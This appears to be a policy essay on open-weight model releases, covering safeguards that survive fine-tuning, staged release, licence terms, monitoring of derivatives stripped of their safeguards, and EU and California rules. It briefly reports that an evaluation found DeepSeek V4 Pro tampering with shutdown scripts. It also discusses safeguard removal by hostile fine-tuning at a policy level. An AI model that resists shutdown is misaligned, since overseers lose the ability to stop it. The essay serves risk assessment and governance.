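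If evaluators test only the unmodified weights, a model with easily removed refusals can score as well as one that lacks the relevant knowledge. DeepSeek partly corrects for this by telling staff that, when a model reaches L2, they should prioritise safeguards that still work after release. But none of the developers' rules discussed so far sets a minimum number of training steps or tokens that a safeguard must withstand. A fixed number would be easy to game because results depend so much on the attack, and the score after a serious attack is a better measure.

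### Releasing in stages

A developer who can't build safeguards that survive modification can delay releasing the weights. In a staged release, the model is available first through a hosted service, then perhaps to approved organisations, and later as a public download. This gives the developer time to spot misuse and defenders time to prepare. Meta, Mistral, Zhipu and Thinking Machines have all done some version of this.

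Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer offering hosted fine-tuning as a step towards open weights may not want to restrict the training data. If the service blocks harmful data, the developer won't see what people would do with the weights. The modified models stay on the developer's machines, so it can study them and switch them off. Some customers could still do real harm before their models are switched off, so the developer would need to watch them closely.

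The most capable attackers may not use a preview, because someone who knows that the weights will be public in three weeks has good reason to wait. A preview that reveals few problems is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. It is better evidence about careless users and about faults that appear in ordinary use.

Staging also has drawbacks for honest users and for the developer. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company gets nothing from the hosted stage, and researchers who need the weights have to wait. The developer pays to run the service while the model gets older and competitors publish theirs. Limiting downloads to approved organisations would help the hospital, but a single leak would make the model public.

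Some technical methods offer a middle ground between releasing a model's weights in full and withholding them. A developer can keep some of the model's layers on its own servers and let users run the rest. Casper and colleagues warn that users might reconstruct the missing layers, and that sending data back and forth makes the model slower. A developer can also encrypt a model so that people can run it only with the developer's cooperation, but so far this has been practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, tens of thousands of times smaller than the largest open ones. Tse and colleagues mention training a dangerous skill into a separate part of the model and leaving that part out of the release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale.

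Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can effectively reduce its risks. Today's built-in safeguards can't provide that evidence for a model that is dangerous once modified, so their proposal would keep such a model at the hosted stage.

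## Licences, monitoring and responsibility after release

Once a developer has published a model's weights, its remaining control over them is mostly legal. The licence sets the terms on which others may use and change the model. Some developers add an acceptable use policy, which Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes as a developer's rules on how people can and can't use its model. These policies usually list banned content and banned fields of use. Websites and social media companies had such policies long before AI developers did, and have enforced them unevenly.

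Licence terms differ widely, even between models from the same company. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 4 but released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0.

| | Llama 4 | Muse Glimmer | Most DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Meta's own | Apache 2.0 | MIT |
| Uses the licence forbids | A long list | None | None |
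| Removing safeguards | Forbidden if intentional | No clause | No clause |
| What modifiers must pass on | The licence, a notice and the name "Llama" | The licence, existing notices and a note of changed files | The copyright notice and licence text |
| Can the developer end the licence after misuse? | Yes | No | No such clause |
| Who bears the risk? | The user | The user | The user |

Muse Spark Open is covered by a third set of Meta terms, the Muse Model License. Meta says the licence's limited commercial terms let many developers use the model for free. According to Mixpeek, a software company, people must log in and accept conditions before they can download the official file from Hugging Face. Someone who gets a copy from another person does not go through this step.

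### The Llama terms

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) allows people to copy, change and redistribute the model, and they own the modifications they make. Anyone who distributes Llama 4 or a derivative must include the licence, so the terms should pass from one modifier to the next.

The licence's restrictions on use apparently don't pass to the next user when a model is distilled from Llama. Someone who trains a model on Llama's outputs and distributes it must put "Llama" at the start of its name. But the duty to pass on the licence covers only Llama, its derivative works and products that contain them. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* treats distillation as a separate case, because the new model may contain nothing of Llama itself.

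Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* is part of the licence. It bans using the model, or letting others use it, for purposes such as weapons development, malware and fraud. The most important clause for modified versions forbids any action "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". The clause also bans helping someone else do this, so it covers anyone who builds or uses a tool for removing Llama 4's safety measures.

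The word "intentionally" protects a clinic that accidentally weakens the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on visit notes. But if the clinic discovers the damage, another clause requires it to tell end users about known dangers.

The policy has no exception for safety research. A team that wanted to repeat FAR.AI's safeguard-removal experiments on Llama 4 would probably violate the policy unless Meta agreed first. Meta invites researchers whose planned use is prohibited to contact it, and considers requests case by case. The ban therefore burdens the people most likely to ask permission and publish their findings.

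The licence puts the risk on the user. Meta supplies the model "as is", and users are "solely responsible" for deciding whether it is appropriate to use or redistribute it and "assume any risks". Users must also indemnify Meta against third-party claims over their use of the model. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has essentially the same clauses, so Meta allocated risk this way before it published its first safety framework.

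### Terms an anonymous modifier can ignore

If someone removes Llama 4's refusals and uploads the modified model under a false name, Meta can terminate the licence, which obliges the uploader to delete the model, and it can sue in California. Neither step achieves much until Meta knows who the uploader is.

Meta can enforce some licence terms without knowing who uploaded a model. Anyone can check the model's public page to see whether the uploader included the licence and put "Llama" in the model's name. If the uploader advertises that the safeguards have been removed, Meta can see that too and ask the hosting site to delete the page.

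Meta says in its FAQ that once people have downloaded a model, it "cannot access, view, or use" their inputs and outputs unless they supply or publish them. So it would probably learn of a banned use only by luck or after the harm had occurred. The indemnity is worth little if Meta can't find the user or the user has no money.

Meta can use the disclaimer of liability in its own defence without having to find whoever misused the model, so the terms protect Meta more dependably than they protect the public. But Meta's protection is limited, because the licence is an agreement between Meta and the user, and a victim of the user's attack never agreed to it.

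Llama models accounted for about three in ten of the stripped-model repositories that 10a Labs counted. That figure covers several generations of Llama, whose terms may differ, so it doesn't measure breaches of the Llama 4 clause. But it does show that Meta's terms haven't kept stripped versions of its models off public sites.

The terms still influence people who want to obey them. Meta gives the example of an electric company in Burlington that is considering using Llama to help run the local grid. The policy forbids this, and a real utility would probably comply, but someone who wanted to cause a blackout there would not.

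Meta has even less recourse under Apache 2.0. The licence text, reproduced on Hugging Face, grants everyone an "irrevocable" copyright licence to make and distribute derivatives. Meta's model card for Muse Glimmer lists uses prohibited by the Apache licence as out of scope, but the licence doesn't prohibit any purpose. The card also mentions a usage policy, though Unsloth's copy has the placeholder "[link]" instead of an address. A hosting site could still delete a version of Glimmer stripped of its safeguards under the site's own rules, but Meta would struggle to name a term that the uploader had broken.

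The same model can also carry different terms in different places, so a person who dislikes one set of conditions can look for a copy with fewer. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* page lists the model under NVIDIA's own Open Model Agreement and the base model under Apache 2.0.

### Three positions on modified versions

A developer's document can take one of three positions on what other people make from a model:

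- **Counted before release**: the developer estimates what a modified version could do, and the estimate affects whether it publishes the weights.
- **Left to the community**: the developer acknowledges that people will change or misuse the model, and offers advice or information to those who want to use it safely.
- **Assigned to the modifier**: whoever changes or uses the model answers for the result.

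These approaches differ in what the developer would do if it learned that a modified version of its model would be dangerous. A developer that counts modified versions as part of its model's risk might keep the weights private. One that leaves them to the community would write a stronger warning, and one that holds the modifier responsible for them could publish the same licence as before.

Meta has taken all three positions in documents published within a year and a half.

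| Meta document | Wording | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 licence, April 2025 | Users "assume any risks" | Assigned to the modifier |
| Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 | Meta "will engage in domain-specific capability training" | Counted before release |
| Muse Glimmer model card, August 2026 | "Developers should perform their own safety testing and tuning" | Left to the community |

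A model card can also assign responsibility. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports in *Llama 4 Model Card* that the card gives developers who deploy Llama 4 the primary responsibility for safety testing. People may fine-tune the model for languages beyond the 12 it supports, but ConductAtlas reads the card as making them solely responsible for reducing the risks. That is reasonable for a shop that wants a chatbot in Icelandic, because it knows its customers and Meta can't test every language. It makes less sense for weapons risks, because the person who fine-tunes the model may be the source of the risk.

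These positions don't have to conflict, because a framework governs the developer's decision to publish, while a licence sets out who is liable if something goes wrong. Similarly, a carmaker can test how its cars behave in crashes above the speed limit and still consider a speeding driver at fault.

It is a problem when a company relies on its advice or its licence and skips the estimate. Meta comes close to this with Muse Glimmer. It describes the full weights as suitable for fine-tuning and lists generating training data for other models among the intended uses, so it invites both fine-tuning and distillation. But Meta reports no hostile fine-tuning tests in the model card. This omission is less worrying for a model this weak than it would be for Muse Spark Open.

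OpenAI combines two positions more consistently in its model card for gpt-oss. It takes hostile fine-tuning into account when assessing the most serious risks, and leaves the everyday protection of customers to the businesses that build on the model.

DeepSeek's policy is harder to classify. Cheng reports that DeepSeek will publish model cards, and technical reports where applicable, partly so that people have the information they need to deploy its models safely in their own settings. The cards must state the licence terms, intended uses and known limitations. This approach leaves responsibility for modified versions largely to the community. The policy goes further at L2, where it says to prioritise lasting safeguards. That instruction makes sense only if DeepSeek expects people to tamper with the model, but the policy as reported includes no estimate of what they could achieve.

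Mistral's usage policy also leaves modified versions to the community.

### What a developer can still do

Liu reports DeepSeek's view that publishing weights weakens its control over how people use them. A developer still has some control and can do at least five things after release.

A developer can watch for dangerous derivatives of its models. Many people who upload a modified model tag the original, so the developer could search for its own models' names every month and run its dangerous-capability tests on a sample. It could concentrate on versions that people advertise as uncensored or have trained heavily in biology or computer security. 10a Labs, an outside group, has tracked models stripped of their safeguards over more than two years, so Meta or OpenAI should be able to do this kind of monitoring too.

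The measures developers have announced are more passive. Meta gives an email address for reporting breaches of its Llama policy and a separate form for reporting risky content. DeepSeek follows public reports and research and takes complaints. Both depend on other people noticing a problem and reporting it.

A developer can also ask hosting companies to restrict a released model. Meta named four platforms where people can download Muse Spark Open and seven that run it for customers over the internet. If a serious problem emerged, Meta could ask those seven to add a filter or stop offering the model. This would not affect private copies. But few people can run a model with 816 billion parameters themselves, so the request would affect a larger share of users than it would for a small model like Glimmer.

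A developer can easily withdraw an official download, but this does not affect copies that people already have. In its FAQ, Meta recommends Llama 3.3 70B as a high-performance replacement to users who can no longer find Llama 3.1 70B in the download flow. The answer does not suggest that Meta withdrew the older model for safety reasons.

The assessment that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI is the clearest case so far of a developer paying for a broad examination of weights already in circulation. A business running V4 Pro could act on the findings, for example by installing guardrails, which made the model much less likely to tamper with shutdown scripts. DeepSeek published its own 12-page risk policy eight days after the assessment came out. It may have learned from the assessment, but it had probably started preparing the policy before then. Concordia didn't fine-tune the weights,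 so it didn't examine what others could turn the model into by modifying it.

Withholding the next model is the strongest response, because only that keeps new weights from circulating. Meta has kept Muse Wonder closed, but neither of the reasons Kitson reports, security and performance, concerns what people had done with Meta's earlier weights. The decision therefore isn't evidence that Meta changed its release plans because of derivatives.

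Finally, a developer can repeat an old worst-case test with newer methods. OpenAI is well placed to do this with gpt-oss, because it already has the training data it used in 2025 and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. None of the model cards or frameworks discussed so far reports that a developer repeated hostile fine-tuning on weights it had already published. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, it relied on its earlier result.

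A second test can't undo the release, but it could change later decisions. If the model that scored 58 on the invented scale after hostile fine-tuning scores 63 a year later with better methods, the developer learns that a year of progress added 5 points to this model's score and can set its next safety margin accordingly. It would also have to retest any new candidate with the better methods. Otherwise, a candidate that scored 62 under the old methods would look safer than the older model at 63, and might pass a marginal test, only because the developer had attacked the older model harder.

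If the developer publishes the new score, attackers will learn which old model is worth revisiting. The developer could tell governments and the people responsible for defences first, and publish the details later.

### What Europe and California require

The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice applies only to models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting took this to mean models from about 5 to 15 companies. A company that publishes its model's weights is still in that group. Constantin reports that the AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its rules, unless they carry systemic risk.

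Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commit to writing a framework. In it they must define levels of risk, outline the safeguards each level requires, say when they will run additional tests, and set out who is responsible for assessing and reducing the risk.

Several of the chapter's principles are relevant to modification. Assessments should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the other software people may build the model into and the computing power available when it runs. This clearly covers tools and agent software. Retraining isn't in that list, but another principle recognises the importance of working with "downstream modifiers" when assessing and reducing risk. Signatories also agree to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. On that reading, a company could hardly call a stripped version unforeseeable,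 since such versions of popular models appear regularly.

Signatories' duties also continue after release. They commit to assess risk throughout a model's life, monitor the model once it is on the market, and take serious incidents into account. If the results warrant it, they must widen the assessment or repeat it in full. Meta's framework is narrower because it requires the estimate after fine-tuning only once, before publication.

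If a signatory finds the risk unacceptable, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again. It can't add safeguards to weights that people have already downloaded, so it has good reason to do its most thorough assessment before publishing the weights.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, so the exact wording of their promises matters. Meta has promised to train a model in dangerous subjects when considering an open release, so skipping that step could break the law as well as the promise. OpenAI's position is less clear because its statement about fine-tuning is in its Preparedness Framework, while the separate framework it wrote to meet Californian and European requirements has no rule on fine-tuning by outsiders. A developer that never mentions fine-tuning has made no promise about it that it could break, which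 gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague.

### Answering for strangers

Developers can reasonably argue that they can't take responsibility for what others do with released weights. They don't know who has the weights, can't see what those people are doing and can't stop them. Even a few small models can have thousands of derivatives, and no company could supervise that many projects.

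It can also be hard to say whose model caused the harm. Suppose someone merges two derivatives of a Llama model, one trained by a university and the other by a hobbyist, adds agent software from a fourth party, and uses the result in an attack. Meta supplied most of the general ability, the university may have supplied the specialist knowledge, the hobbyist removed the refusals, and the attacker chose to do harm. Making Meta pay for all the damage would ignore the other contributions and, as Bommasani and colleagues warned, discourage open releases.

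This is a good argument against unlimited liability. It is a much weaker reason to ignore modified versions when deciding whether to publish, because publishing is the developer's own act. To make that decision, the developer only needs to know that somebody will probably strip the safeguards, not who. Meta's Llama 4 policy forbids stripping them, which shows that Meta expects it, since a company has little reason to forbid something it doesn't expect.

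Developers already plan for misuse by users when they host a model. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* found that the first Muse Spark probably reached High for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. Meta judged the risk of offering the model within its Meta AI service acceptable only with several layers of protection in place. Those protections exist because some users will try to misuse the service, and Meta did not disclaim responsibility for guarding against them. Meta has fewer ways to stop the same people when it releases a model's weights, but it can foresee their misuse just as well.

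A developer also shouldn't have to account for modifications it can't foresee. It can reasonably plan for people who remove the model's refusals, connect the model to a search engine or train it on data that a well-funded team could collect, but it can't measure the effect of a training method that nobody has invented yet.

A person who modifies a model is still responsible for doing so, even if the developer considered modified versions before releasing the weights. But that person may be anonymous, and may have no duties under European law for removing the model's refusals. If the developer didn't consider modified versions when deciding whether to release the weights, nobody took responsibility for them while the weights could still be kept private.
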